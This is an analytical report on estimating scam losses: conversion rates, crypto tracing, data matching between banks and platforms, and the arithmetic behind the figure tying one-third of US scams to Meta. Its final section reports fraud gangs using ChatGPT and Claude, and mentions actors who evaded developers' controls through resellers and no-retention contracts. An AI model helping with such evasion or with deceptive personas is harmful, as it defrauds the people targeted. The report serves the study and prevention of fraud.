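The last column gives conversion rates for the same 28 sales. The highest is about 33,000 times the lowest, so anyone who reuses one has to know its unit. The visit data also needed cleaning because automated programs, such as those that security researchers use to inspect suspicious links, made 87% of the requests to the site (not counting images) from only 10% of the internet addresses. Such programs may also inflate a platform's count of clicks on a scam ad.

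The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The relays handled about 1.5% of Storm's computers, so the team estimated revenue of around $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or $3.5 million a year if the campaign had run without a break. An IBM employee had claimed that Storm's spam was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day". The new estimate was based on much better evidence, but it was still rough, because with only 28 sales, chance alone gives a 95% range of about $2.3 million to $5.1 million, and the 1.5% is itself an estimate.

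These figures are revenue, which isn't the same as victims' losses, because many customers of such pharmacies want the pills and receive them. The researchers called the study one of the most complex measurement projects their group had ever attempted, and it depended on a criminal network whose commands outsiders could intercept and rewrite. The method can't measure romance or investment scams, in which a person talks to the victim for weeks.

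### Counting orders with test purchases

Three years later, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues used a simpler way to count sales in *Show Me the Money*. Many online shops number their orders consecutively. If a researcher places an order numbered 10,000 and a second numbered 12,000 a week later, other customers placed 1,999 orders in between.

The researchers placed 202 orders with seven pharmacy networks and three sellers of counterfeit software. To test whether each order raised the order number by one, they bought twice within seconds and compared the two numbers. At one network the number always rose by two, so they halved that network's count. They also paid with different brands of card, in case each brand had its own sequence.

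The seven pharmacy networks received more than 82,000 orders a month, and the software sellers more than 37,000. Both figures are upper limits on completed sales, because the shops assigned each order a number before the customer's bank approved the payment. Visa had reported that banks declined 14% of payments made without the physical card.

Leaked accounts from the payment processor of one network, Rx-Promotion, made it possible to check the method. They showed sales of $609,000 over 27 days in 2010. Kanich and colleagues estimated 385 orders a day at about $57 each, which gives $595,000 for the same number of days. They suspect the match is partly luck, since their method counts too many orders and probably sets the price too low, but an error of several times the true revenue would have been obvious.

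The results also provide a rare check on a 2004 poll in six countries, in which 13% of respondents said they had bought drugs advertised in spam. That rate would imply more than 30 million customers in the United States alone. The seven networks, which included five of the six largest, took about a million orders a year worldwide. The difference in years may explain some of the gap, but exaggeration by respondents probably explains much of it.

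At the shops' lowest prices, roughly $20 to $55 an order, 202 purchases would cost between $4,000 and $11,000. The method also takes researchers' time, and they have to arrange cards, addresses and phone numbers that look like those of ordinary customers. The money goes to criminals, which limits how widely researchers can use the method. Shops can also defeat it easily by numbering orders differently. The team left out one pharmacy network because its order numbers contained the time of purchase, and another because it used several sequences at once.

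Investigators could try something similar on a fake trading site that numbers its accounts consecutively. They would learn how many people had registered, but not how many had deposited money or which ad had brought them there. A shop's order numbers likewise cover all its sales, however the customers found it, so they help to measure total revenue but not one platform's share.

### Why old conversion rates don't carry over

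Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against using their 2008 rates in any other context, which would include multiplying one by today's count of abusive messages. Their own data support this warning. In the same spring, Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that led to malicious software. The share of those emails that succeeded was 47 times as high as for the pharmacy emails, although the same botnet sent both.

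Rates also differ between countries and over time. In the 2008 study, 2% of visitors to the pharmacy site put something in their cart. On another pharmacy's sites in 2010, 0.5% did. Within the same five days, the rate at the second pharmacy was eight times as high for visitors from the United States (0.72%) as for those from the Philippines (0.09%).

Modern investment scams differ even more, because the target has usually replied to someone before the fraudster asks for money. The pharmacy's rate per email would predict 0.0016 payments from the 20,000 abusive conversations in the earlier example, but 100 of them ended in a payment. The average loss differs too, since a spam purchase came to about $100 and an investment scam can take someone's life savings.

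The design is more useful than the number, because a messaging app could use it to survey a random sample of the people whom banned scam accounts had contacted and ask whether they had paid. If 50 of 10,000 respondents had paid, the conversion rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.37% to 0.66%. That rate would apply only to that app, that year and the kinds of scam whose accounts the app had banned. As in any fraud survey, victims might respond at a different rate from other people.

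### Tracing crypto payments

Cryptocurrency payments are unusually visible because a blockchain is a public ledger that lists every transfer between addresses, with its date and amount. The ledger doesn't name the owners, so an analyst has to work out which addresses belong to fraudsters.

The largest academic attempt is Griffin and Mei's *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, which studies "pig butchering", a type of scam in which the fraudster builds a friendship or romance with the victim before proposing a fake investment. "Slavery" refers to the people whom gangs in Southeast Asia hold captive and force to run the scams. The paper traces crypto flows mainly on the Ethereum blockchain.

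1. Griffin and Mei began with 4,512 Ethereum addresses to which victims had reportedly been told to send money.
2. They followed the money through up to five further transfers. They stopped earlier if it reached an exchange or another known service, or an address with more than 2,000 transactions, which might belong to a business with many customers.
3. Where the money reached an exchange, they looked at the *deposit address*, which the exchange assigns to a single customer. They kept only those that had received more than $100,000, because fraudsters also send small "profits" back to victims to win their trust.
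4. They then looked for other deposit addresses with the same owner. If one outside address had paid into two deposit addresses, they assumed that the same customer controlled both.

The final step increased the number of deposit addresses from 4,479, which had received $31.3 billion, to 89,583, which had received $94.6 billion. Two-thirds of the total therefore depends on the assumption about common ownership. That assumption is reasonable for most private users, but it would fail for a money changer who pays into the accounts of several clients.

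For 2021 to 2023 the total averages $27.8 billion a year. Changing the tracing rules moves this average between $16.9 billion and $33.8 billion, with the $100,000 threshold making the most difference. Griffin and Mei also took 27,868 addresses reported for other kinds of scam, such as phishing, and found only 648 of them in their network. This suggests that the method seldom picks up other scams, but it doesn't test how often the method picks up lawful businesses, or launderers who also work for other criminals.

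### From flows to losses

The $27.8 billion is the amount that entered suspicious accounts, and the same stolen dollar can be counted more than once. If a gang deposits $1 million at the exchange OKX, withdraws it and deposits it at Binance, the total rises by $2 million, but victims have lost $1 million. Griffin and Mei say this clearly, yet readers have often missed it. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of $75.3 billion, and a magazine article described the whole sum as stolen, as the blog post *More on Pig Butchering* (2024) pointed out. Texas McCombs' *Romance Fraud* (2024), which announced a talk by Griffin at his own university, made the same mistake.

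To get closer to losses, Griffin and Mei traced the money backwards. They counted payments under $500,000 that went directly from five exchanges popular with Western customers, including Coinbase and Kraken, to addresses in the network. They excluded larger payments because those were more likely to be gangs moving their own funds. They found $5.6 billion a year, in about 454,000 payments averaging just over $12,000.

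The paper calls this a lower bound on the losses of victims who used Western exchanges. The network contains only addresses that the tracing reached, so it may miss some losses. But the figure is a lower bound only if those addresses belong to fraudsters and the payments come from victims. If a quarter of the money came from customers of a lawful business included by mistake, the traced losses would fall to $4.2 billion.

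Griffin and Mei check the $5.6 billion figure against losses reported by victims. About 25,000 accounts at Western exchanges received what look like trust-building payments. Dividing $5.6 billion by that number gives roughly $224,000 per account, close to the average loss of $210,760 in an anti-scam organisation's survey of 550 American victims. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because many victims never receive such a payment and the survey probably attracted people with unusually large losses.

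Chainalysis, which sells blockchain tracing to exchanges and governments, publishes its own totals. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), submitted to a US Senate committee, gives an estimate of $17 billion taken by crypto scams worldwide in 2025. The company had identified $14 billion and expected to find the rest later, as it had in earlier years. Such revisions can be very large. According to Griffin and Mei, Chainalysis's 2024 report put scam revenue in 2023 at $4.6 billion, but Burns Koven's testimony puts it above $12 billion in each of the past five years. According to Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), the company's figure for all illicit crypto in 2023 rose from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. A newly published figure is therefore not comparable with an earlier year's revised figure.

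Outsiders can't easily check either set of results. Chainalysis doesn't publish its full list of addresses, and Griffin owns the firm whose tracing tools he and Mei used. Both sets of results also omit money that victims send by bank wire or hand over in cash, as some of the Morocoin investors did, unless the gang later converts it into crypto through an identified address.

Unlike complaints, tracing can find victims who told nobody. A man in his sixties who had lost his life savings of about $465,000 gave Griffin and Mei the details of his payments. His money had gone to a collecting address that was also receiving funds from many other customers of Coinbase and Crypto.com. If investigators compared such payments with the complaints in Sentinel and IC3, they could estimate the reporting rate for large losses, a figure the FTC's calculation lacks.

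However, the ledger has no record of the ad, the messaging app or the AI model. Tracing can show that a victim paid, but the connection to a platform has to come from another source, such as the victim or a chat in which the fraudster gave the wallet address.

### Scams that bought AI tools

Chainalysis has also compared scams that used AI with those that didn't. Some gangs buy face-swapping software, deepfakes or language models from Chinese-language vendors, often through Telegram, and pay in crypto, so Chainalysis can find payments from a scam's wallets to a vendor's. Burns Koven presented the results in January 2026.

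| | Linked to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

She takes the larger number of transfers as a sign that AI lets fraudsters handle more victims at once. That may be true, but the comparison would look the same if AI had no effect. Suppose that large gangs take $5 million per operation and small ones $500,000, with or without AI. If large gangs run 60% of the operations linked to a vendor and 5% of the others, the averages are $3.2 million and $725,000. The whole difference would come from large gangs being more likely to buy AI tools.

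The same testimony contains good evidence that something like this is happening. Scams run with purchased phishing kits (ready-made packages for building fake websites) take 688 times as much money as "regular scams", and those run with social media accounts bought in bulk take 238 times as much. This is probably because serious operations buy all these things and small ones buy none of them. A kit is unlikely to make the same gang 688 times as productive.

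The way Chainalysis finds the links adds to the problem, because a gang that pays a hundred suppliers is more likely than one that pays five to have paid a vendor the company has identified. Gangs may also succeed first and then spend their takings on better tools.

Another error works in the opposite direction. Burns Koven notes that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, so the group without a visible link includes an unknown number of AI users. If AI does raise takings, this understates the difference between the two groups. Nobody has measured either error, so the 4.5 can't be corrected into an estimate of added loss.

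A better comparison would follow each operation before and after its first purchase from an AI vendor, alongside operations of similar size that bought later. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of a gang's decision to expand. The comparison would also cover only what these vendors sell, so a gang that writes its messages with an ordinary chatbot subscription would appear in the data as having no link to AI.

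### What banks and platforms exchange

For frauds paid by bank transfer, a bank and a platform could match their records to see which contacts on the platform led to payments. Raval's comparison of customer lists with complaints showed how much this kind of matching can reveal.

Banks and platforms have started to share data, but mainly to remove fraudsters. Meta's scheme with UK banks is called the Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange. *UK Payment Regulator's APP Fraud Investigation* (Franklin, 2026) describes it as a way for banks to pass intelligence directly to Meta, which extended it to more banks after a pilot. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google helped found in 2024, pools suspicious web addresses and similar signals from many organisations.

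Governments have also added duties. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in 2025, allows the government to require banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to report scam intelligence to a regulator. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, set rules on who bears the loss from certain phishing scams, but it covered banks and telecoms companies, not ad networks or messaging apps. In the EU, negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 that a platform should compensate banks for refunds to victims if it knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Claims under such a rule would produce records linking particular ads to particular payments, but only for ads that someone had already reported.

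Little of this would support an estimate of losses. To take down a fake shop, a platform needs the shop's web address and a reason to think it is fraudulent. An analyst estimating losses also needs the amount, the date and some assurance that the cases are complete or a random sample. If a bank forwards only its most useful leads, large, active gangs will be overrepresented among them.

The exchange would be much more informative if the bank drew 1,000 fraud cases at random and sent the platform whatever identifies the fraudster in each, such as a phone number, a profile name or a link. If the platform found 220 of them in its records, it was involved in at least about 22% of the bank's cases, with a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points. Making each case's chance of selection proportional to the amount lost would give the share of the money lost in cases involving the platform. The true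 share would probably be higher, because some victims no longer have the fraudster's details.

The sample should include more than one type of payment. Finextra's *PSR calls for data sharing between banks and technology platforms* quotes NatWest's director of fraud prevention, Nick Perkins, as saying that fraud was moving from bank transfers to cards after the UK's new refund rules. In a study limited to transfers, that move would look like a fall in losses.

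### Counting matches without revealing the lists

Banks and platforms have good reasons not to send each other their customers' details. *Private set intersection* is a cryptographic technique that lets two organisations count the entries their lists have in common without revealing the lists.

Replacing each phone number with a scrambled code isn't enough. The UK has about a billion possible mobile numbers, so a computer could scramble all of them and look up the results. The organisations need secret keys as well. In one common version, both first use the same public formula to turn each phone number into a large number *x*. The bank raises each *x* to a secret power *a*, and the platform raises each of its own to a secret power *b*. They exchange the results, and each side then applies its own power to the other's list. Since

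(*x*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*x*ᵇ)ᵃ,

a phone number on both lists ends up as the same value on both, whichever key came first.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes it impractical to work backwards to *x*. A toy version might use the prime 23, with *x* = 4, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The bank's step turns 4 into 18, and the platform's step turns 18 into 3. In the other order, 4 becomes 12 and then also 3.

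The platform shuffles the bank's list before returning it, because the bank could use the original order to work out which of its customers had matched. The bank then learns only the number of matches. More elaborate versions can also add up amounts attached to the matching entries. The two sides might learn that 60 customers matched and had lost £480,000 in total, but nothing about any individual. In 2019 Google released Private Join and Compute, free software for such calculations.

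The technique protects the data but doesn't fix inconsistencies in it, so a phone number won't match if one organisation stores it with the country code and the other without. A match on the victim's number doesn't show that the platform played any part in the loss, so it is better to match the fraudster's number or account. Both sides also have to agree on a minimum list size, because a bank that submitted a single name would learn whether that person is on the platform's list.

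### Estimating the cases on neither list

Even a perfect match leaves out frauds that neither organisation recorded. *Capture-recapture*, which biologists use to count fish, estimates their number from the overlap. Suppose a platform has a list of 400 fraud cases, a bank has a list of 300, and 60 cases are on both. The platform has caught 60 of the bank's 300 cases, or 20%. If it catches 20% of all cases, its 400 must be a fifth of the total, which is therefore 2,000. In general,

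total cases ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of cases on both. Here 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000. The two lists together contain 640 different cases, so about 1,360 are on neither. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

This interval assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other, but often it does. Victims with large losses may complain to both the bank and the platform, and a bank may advise its customers to report the fraudster to the platform too. If cases on the bank's list are *k* times as likely as the average case to be on the platform's list, the formula gives the true total divided by *k*. With *k* = 2, the estimate of 2,000 in the example would mean there were 4,000 cases. If the platform and the bank tend to catch different frauds, *k* is below 1 and the estimate is too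 high. We can't work out *k* from the two lists, because any value that implies a total of at least 640 fits the same three numbers.

Data sharing can create this kind of dependence. Suppose the bank sends all 300 of its cases to the platform, which adds them to its own list. The platform now has 640 cases, including all 300 of the bank's, so the formula gives 640 × 300 / 300 = 640. This estimate leaves out every case that neither organisation recorded. To prevent this, both organisations would need to note how they first learned of each case and exclude from their own lists those that came from the other.

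Separating large losses from small ones removes some of the dependence. In this version of the example the totals are the same as before.

| Loss | Platform's list | Bank's list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 | 200 | 50 | 800 |
| Small | 200 | 100 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Sum of the two groups | 400 | 300 | 60 | 2,800 |

Treating all the cases alike gave 2,000, which is 800 too few if the assumption holds within each group. A third list, such as police reports, would also help, because an analyst could then estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other. It still wouldn't reveal victims who tell nobody and aren't detected by any platform.

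The formula also requires that every case could appear on either list, which is difficult to ensure when the platform can't see payments. Many of its 400 cases may be attempts in which the target never paid, and those could never be on the bank's list of losses. If only 200 of them ended in a payment, the estimate falls to 200 × 300 / 60 = 1,000. The bank also has to leave out frauds that never touched the platform. If that removed 100 of its 300 cases, the estimate would fall further, to 200 × 200 / 60, or about 670.

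Matching errors also matter, because *m* is usually the smallest of the three numbers. If the organisations recognised only 45 of the 60 shared cases in the original example, the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 2,667. Multiplying any of these totals by the bank's average loss assumes that unrecorded cases had the same average loss, but they may well have been smaller.

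## Multiplying a share by a total

Matching records requires a bank and a platform to cooperate, which outsiders can seldom arrange. But they can usually find published figures for a platform's share of fraud cases and for total national fraud losses. *Ratio extrapolation* means multiplying a share measured in one dataset by a total measured in another. Because this method needs no linked data or permission and gives an answer in dollars, it is the usual source of headline figures about a single platform.

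The method works best when the two datasets cover nearly the same fraud. In the Payment Systems Regulator's data for 2023, scams that began on Meta's platforms accounted for £62.7 million of the £341 million lost, or 18%. Applying that share to UK Finance's wider total of £459.7 million gives about £83 million. The country, year and type of fraud match, so the analyst only has to assume that scams from Meta's platforms made up the same share of losses at the smaller firms in UK Finance's total as at the 14 largest banking groups in the regulator's data.

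With less similar datasets, errors can enter through either number:

estimate / true loss = (share used / true share) × (total used / true total).

The true share is the platform's share of the money lost in the frauds the total covers. If the share is three times too large and the total twice too large, the estimate is six times too large.

### One third of $158.3 billion

In an internal presentation in May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that one in three successful US scams involved the company's platforms. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported this on November 6. Sixteen days later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent a letter asking the heads of the FTC and the SEC to investigate Meta (U.S. Senate, 2025). They multiplied the one-third share by an FTC figure of $158.3 billion for overall fraud, which gives $52.8 billion. They wrote that this would suggest Meta was "responsible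 for more than $50 billion in consumer loss ...".

The Reuters article doesn't explain how the staff arrived at one third. Meta normally can't see whether a scam on its platforms ended in a payment, so the staff must have relied on outside data or on assumptions about which scams succeeded. The figure may itself be an extrapolation.

### What "involved" covers

Meta's platforms can be involved in scams in very different ways. Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, asked how much of that involvement was "simply WhatsApp being used to talk to victims". He thought it was hardly fair to blame Meta for running an encrypted messaging app if Meta's ads hadn't lured the victims.

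The senators' letter mentions the one third right after Meta's estimated revenue from scam ads, so a reader could easily read the $50 billion as losses from ads. But Meta also counts what it calls "organic" scams, which use no paid advertising, such as fake listings on Facebook Marketplace and invented dating profiles. A December 2024 presentation estimated that users were exposed to 22 billion organic scam attempts a day, on top of 15 billion scam ads. Ads therefore made up about 40% of the daily total, although their share of the losses could be quite different.

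One organic scam in the Reuters article began when someone hacked the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and started using it to promote crypto investments. A former colleague who trusted her lost C$40,000. She had reported the hack to Meta about a month before he called her, and she estimates that the company received more than 100 reports before it took the account down. A count of "involved" scams would give this case the same weight as one in which a fraudster phoned a stranger and later sent the bank details over WhatsApp.

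### Cases or money

"A third of all successful scams" sounds like a share of cases, but the senators applied it to the money lost. Meta's share of cases equals its share of losses only if victims of scams involving Meta lose as much, on average, as victims of other scams. In the UK data, Meta's platforms accounted for 54% of the cases and 18% of the money lost.

The Reuters article mistakenly describes the 54% as a share of losses. Anyone who relied on that description would put the losses from scams that began on Meta's platforms at £184 million instead of £62.7 million. The senators cite the 54% in support of Meta's internal estimate and correctly describe it as a share of scams, but they leave out the 18%.

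In American fraud reports, social media's share of the money lost appears to be about 1.3 times its share of the cases, whereas in the UK Meta's share of the money was a third of its share of the cases. Business Law Today's *Consumer Sentinel Data as a Business Law Tool* breaks down the losses in 2024 reports by how the fraudster first made contact. Social media accounts for $1.86 billion, or about 36.5% of the losses in reports that named one of the standard contact methods. The FTC found that social media was the starting point of 28% of such reports in 2025, so the American ratio compares money from one year with cases from the next.

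Some of the gap comes from differences in the types of fraud. More than half of the money Americans reported losing to social media scams in 2025 went to investment scammers, while UK cases on Meta's platforms were mostly purchase scams. Some of it may also come from who complains. A person who loses $40 to a fake shop has a good reason to tell the bank, which may refund the money, but much less reason to tell the FTC. American complaints would then leave out many of the small cases that lower the UK average.

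Missing answers affect the share too. The $1.86 billion is only 15% of the $12.5 billion in total losses reported for 2024, but more than half of that total comes from reports that named no contact method or one outside the standard list.

### Which frauds, which year, and which end of the range

The FTC's total covers consumer fraud of every kind, including phone scams, worthless supplements and false debt-relief offers. Multiplying it by one third makes sense only if Meta's staff defined "successful scams" as broadly. If they counted only scams that began online, and these made up 60% of the money lost, a third of that would be 20% of the FTC's total.

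The years don't match either. The $158.3 billion is for 2023, the presentation dates from May 2025, and "last year" in the letter means 2024. This mismatch lowered the senators' figure by a fairly small amount. Nine days after the letter, the FTC published its range for 2024, and the top of that range is 24% higher than the $158.3 billion.

The choice of estimate within the range matters far more. The FTC (2024) report that the senators cite gives two estimates for 2023, $23.7 billion and $158.3 billion, which differ in the assumed share of large losses that victims report. A third of the lower estimate is $7.9 billion.

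The upper figure often appears without the lower one. AARP wrote that the FTC had estimated 2023 losses to be "more like $158.3 billion". The Spokesman-Review wrote that losses in 2024 could be "as high as $195.9 billion", which at least shows that the figure is the top of a range.

### From involvement to responsibility

Finally, the senators changed "involved" to "responsible". In Gallup's survey, 45% of scams included a phone call at some point. By the same arithmetic, phone companies would be responsible for $71 billion of the $158.3 billion, and many of those dollars would also be in Meta's $52.8 billion.

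Added loss is closer to what people usually mean by responsibility, but estimating it requires knowing what the fraudsters would have done without Meta. An internal Meta review from April 2025 looked at online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that "It is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google." If so, some fraudsters would have earned less elsewhere, and the added loss is above zero, though the review doesn't show by how much.

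Responsibility also depends on what a company knew and could have done. The senators had better evidence of this than their multiplication. According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said this number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. An investigator could try to measure the losses from advertisers that Meta left active after its systems flagged them as likely fraudsters. That sum would be much smaller than the involved loss, and much easier to connect with a decision by the company.

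### The case for publishing the figure anyway

The senators were asking for an investigation, and a rough figure may be good enough for that. Fortune (2026) says people reported to the FTC in 2025 that they had lost $794 million to scams that began on Facebook, $425 million to those that began on WhatsApp and $234 million to those that began on Instagram. That is $1.45 billion without extrapolating or allowing for victims who didn't report. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. If the harm is clearly in the billions, regulators have reason to investigate whether the true number is $5 billion or $50 billion. They can also demand the May 2025 presentation and find out what the one-third figure means. Meta has the data to produce a better estimate, and an unflattering public number gives it a reason to do so.

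However, the same request doesn't require the multiplication. Consumer Reports (2025), a US consumer organisation, cited the one third in a letter to the FTC nine days before the senators' letter, without converting it into dollars. It argued that Meta's conduct was an "unfair" practice under US law. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC can apply that test without knowing whether the injury was $8 billion or $53 billion.

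An inflated number also gives the company something to attack. According to PYMNTS, Stone said that the senators' letter "makes claims that are exaggerated and wrong" and that Meta fights fraud aggressively. He had earlier told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of the company's approach. The Reuters article includes no response from Meta to the one-third estimate.

### The calculation with both ends of the range

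The FTC's range is for 2024, the same year used in the senators' letter. The table below is an illustration, because nobody outside Meta knows whether the one third is a share of cases, and nobody has measured the matching share of money.

| Meta's assumed share of the money | With the FTC's low total, $31.3 billion | With its high total, $195.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One third, equal to its share of cases | $10.4 billion | $65.3 billion |
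| One ninth, or a third of its share of cases, as in the UK | $3.5 billion | $21.8 billion |

The largest of the four results is almost 19 times the smallest. All four are estimates of involved loss and use the same estimate by Meta's staff.

### How the errors combine

Multiplying factors also multiplies their relative errors. If two factors are each 50% too high, the product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the true value. If three factors are each twice their true value, the product is eight times the true value.

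The factors are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent errors add. Suppose each of three factors has a 95% range from half its central value to twice that value. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the product's 95% range extends a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, in each direction from its central value. Multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together would give a factor of 8.

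When the ranges are lopsided or the formula has more parts than a simple product, simulation is easier than algebra. The analyst draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The middle 90% of the results is the 90% range for the loss.

For Meta and 2024, the inputs might be these:

| Factor | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's share of cases | 25% to 44% | Its staff's estimate of a third, with room for error |
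| Share of money divided by share of cases | 0.33 to 1.33 | UK bank data at the low end, US complaints at the high end |
| Total US fraud losses | $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion | The FTC's range |

If each factor follows a lognormal distribution and the errors are independent, the median loss is about $17 billion and the 90% range is $5.3 billion to $57 billion. About 7% of draws exceed $50 billion. Multiplying the three low ends gives $2.6 billion, and the three high ends give $115 billion.

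These results depend on judgments that another analyst could reasonably make differently. The FTC did not say that the true value had a 90% chance of lying within its range, and the lognormal distribution puts the most likely values well below the middle of that range in dollars. A simulation adds no information beyond its inputs, but it requires the analyst to state every assumption, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it and rerun the simulation.

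### Errors with a common source

The simulation above draws each factor separately, which is wrong if the same unknown affects two of them. One such unknown is the reporting rate for large losses. In the FTC's calculation for 2024, smaller losses come to $19.5 billion after scaling up, and larger ones to $11.8 billion divided by this rate. Suppose Meta's platforms are involved in 40% of the larger losses by value and 15% of the smaller ones. At a reporting rate of 50%, the national total is $43 billion and Meta's share is 29%. At a rate of 10%, the total is $138 billion and the share is 36%. An analyst who sets the rate too high will therefore underestimate both the total and Meta's share.

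Treating such errors as independent makes the final range too narrow. In the simulation for Meta, the 90% range would widen from $5.3–57 billion to $3.4–89 billion if the total and the ratio of money to cases were always wrong in the same direction and to a matching degree. The best remedy is to draw the shared unknown, here the reporting rate, once per round and calculate both factors from it.

Shared sources can also make separate estimates seem to confirm each other. A third of the Consumer Federation of America's $148.2 billion for 2025 is $49.4 billion, very close to the senators' figure. But both calculations take the one-third share from the same presentation, and both totals are scaled up from complaints using low reporting rates that nobody has measured for large losses. If those rates are too low, both results are too high.

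### Finding the factor to measure next

The analyst can also use the simulation to find which measurement would help most. They fix each factor in turn at its central value, as if someone had measured it perfectly, and check how much the range narrows.

| Factor known exactly | 90% range for the loss |
|---|---|
| None | $5.3 billion to $57 billion |
| Meta's share of cases | $5.5 billion to $55 billion |
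| Share of money divided by share of cases | $6.6 billion to $45 billion |
| Total US fraud losses | $8.2 billion to $37 billion |

Learning Meta's exact share of cases would hardly improve the estimate, even though the one-third figure drew all the attention. The share contributes about 6% of the variance on the logarithmic scale, compared with 34% for the ratio and 60% for the national total. A better national total would also improve the estimate for every other platform. The most useful step would therefore be to measure how often people report large losses, for example by looking up the customers of fake trading sites in the complaint databases.

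For Meta alone, it would make sense to measure the share of money directly and drop the first two factors. Meta could look up a bank's random sample of fraud cases, weighted by the amount lost. Investment scams deserve the most care because Meta's share of them largely determines its share of the total. They made up about half of all reported losses in 2025, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress.

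### Rules for judging an estimate

1. Trace both numbers to the documents they came from. The date, the definition and the other end of the range often disappear when someone quotes a figure second-hand.
2. Write the unit beside each number. A share of cases multiplied by dollars needs a further factor, the average loss in the platform's cases divided by the average loss in all cases. If the analyst has left that factor out, he or she has assumed that it equals 1.
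3. Apply the same arithmetic to another service, such as email or the phone network. If the result is absurd, the method is too weak to single out one company.
4. Calculate the reporting rate that the estimate implies, by dividing the reported losses by the estimated ones, and look for a measurement of that rate among people with similar losses.
5. Check the verb. "Involved in", "added" and "responsible for" refer to different sums of money, and a share of involvement supports only the first.
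6. Ask what decision the figure is for. If the low end of the range would already justify the decision, use the low end, since critics will find it much harder to dismiss.

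## What AI developers can observe and have published

No AI developer appears to have published an estimate like the one by Meta staff that one in three successful US scams involved Meta's platforms. To produce one, a developer would first have to count the frauds in which someone used its model. The developer's records make this count harder, even though they contain information that an ad network doesn't have.

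### What the records contain

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can store every prompt and answer, along with the account's email address, payment details and IP address. Investigators use these records to link accounts to each other and to outside reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a hacking case in which a ChatGPT account's email address had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

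Gangs also use AI for office work, which can let AI developers see internal administration, such as bookkeeping, that advertisers don't share with an ad network. OpenAI reported that a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its financial accounts.

An AI developer cannot see what happens to a text after someone copies it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the latest threat report from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledges that the company's view of an influence operation ends when the operation goes live. The developer's records would be the same whether a fraudster sent a generated message to one person, sent it to 10,000 people, or deleted it. An ad network, by contrast, would know how many people had seen a message it carried.

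One request can also produce many messages. A gang, probably in Cambodia, filled WhatsApp groups with an "investment expert" and several fake investors, who discussed their trades in front of anyone who joined. OpenAI learned how this looked to targets because the gang happened to text one of its investigators. The gang had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block, so a count of requests would record it as one use.

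### Requests that look innocent

Most of what scammers ask ChatGPT to do is simple work such as translation. A request to translate "Good morning, did you sleep well?" into English could come from a fraudster or from someone in a long-distance relationship. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. A sampling audit for fraud should likewise sample accounts, or groups of linked accounts, because even a careful judge couldn't classify many of the conversations in isolation.

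Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a fraud in which a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude wrote for about three-quarters of the profiles, and paid workers behind the rest handled video calls. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Each of the thousands of conversations looked harmless on its own, with neither the deception nor the charges visible in it.

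Because the studio's software connected Claude directly to the apps, Anthropic could see much more than if a fraudster had copied text by hand. Over two weeks in April 2026, it found more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them, and about 2.36 million messages. An analyst could count this abuse as one operator or 20 apps, or by the number of personas, targets or messages, and each count would need its own conversion rate.

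Anthropic gives no figure for how much users spent. They bought in-app coins to keep chatting, so Apple and Google should have records of the coins sold through their app stores, but the apps could also redirect payments to other processors. The 25,000 people would have spent $500,000 in total at an average of $20 each, or $5 million at $200. Anthropic could not tell from Claude's conversations which is closer.

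### Uses that leave little or no record

How much a developer sees depends on how the fraudster reaches the model.

| Route to the model | What the developer can see |
|---|---|
| Chat subscription, with text copied by hand | Prompts, answers and any replies the fraudster pastes in |
| Software connected to the model | Often both sides of the conversation |
| A reseller | Requests, but the reseller's account details instead of the fraudster's |
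| A business contract with no data retention | Account and billing data, but little of the conversations afterwards |
| An open-weight model on the fraudster's own computer | Nothing |

Resellers are common. The dating-app studio bought access through Chinese resellers, which helped it get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic also reports that researchers linked to some states evaded its controls on biological work by abusing no-retention contracts, among other methods. A fraudster could abuse these contracts to hide too.

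Even the user may not know which model wrote a text. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Another group sold discounted access to what it called Claude but sent the requests to a different model. Police who found a Kimi subscription on a scammer's laptop could therefore attribute the fraud to the wrong developer.

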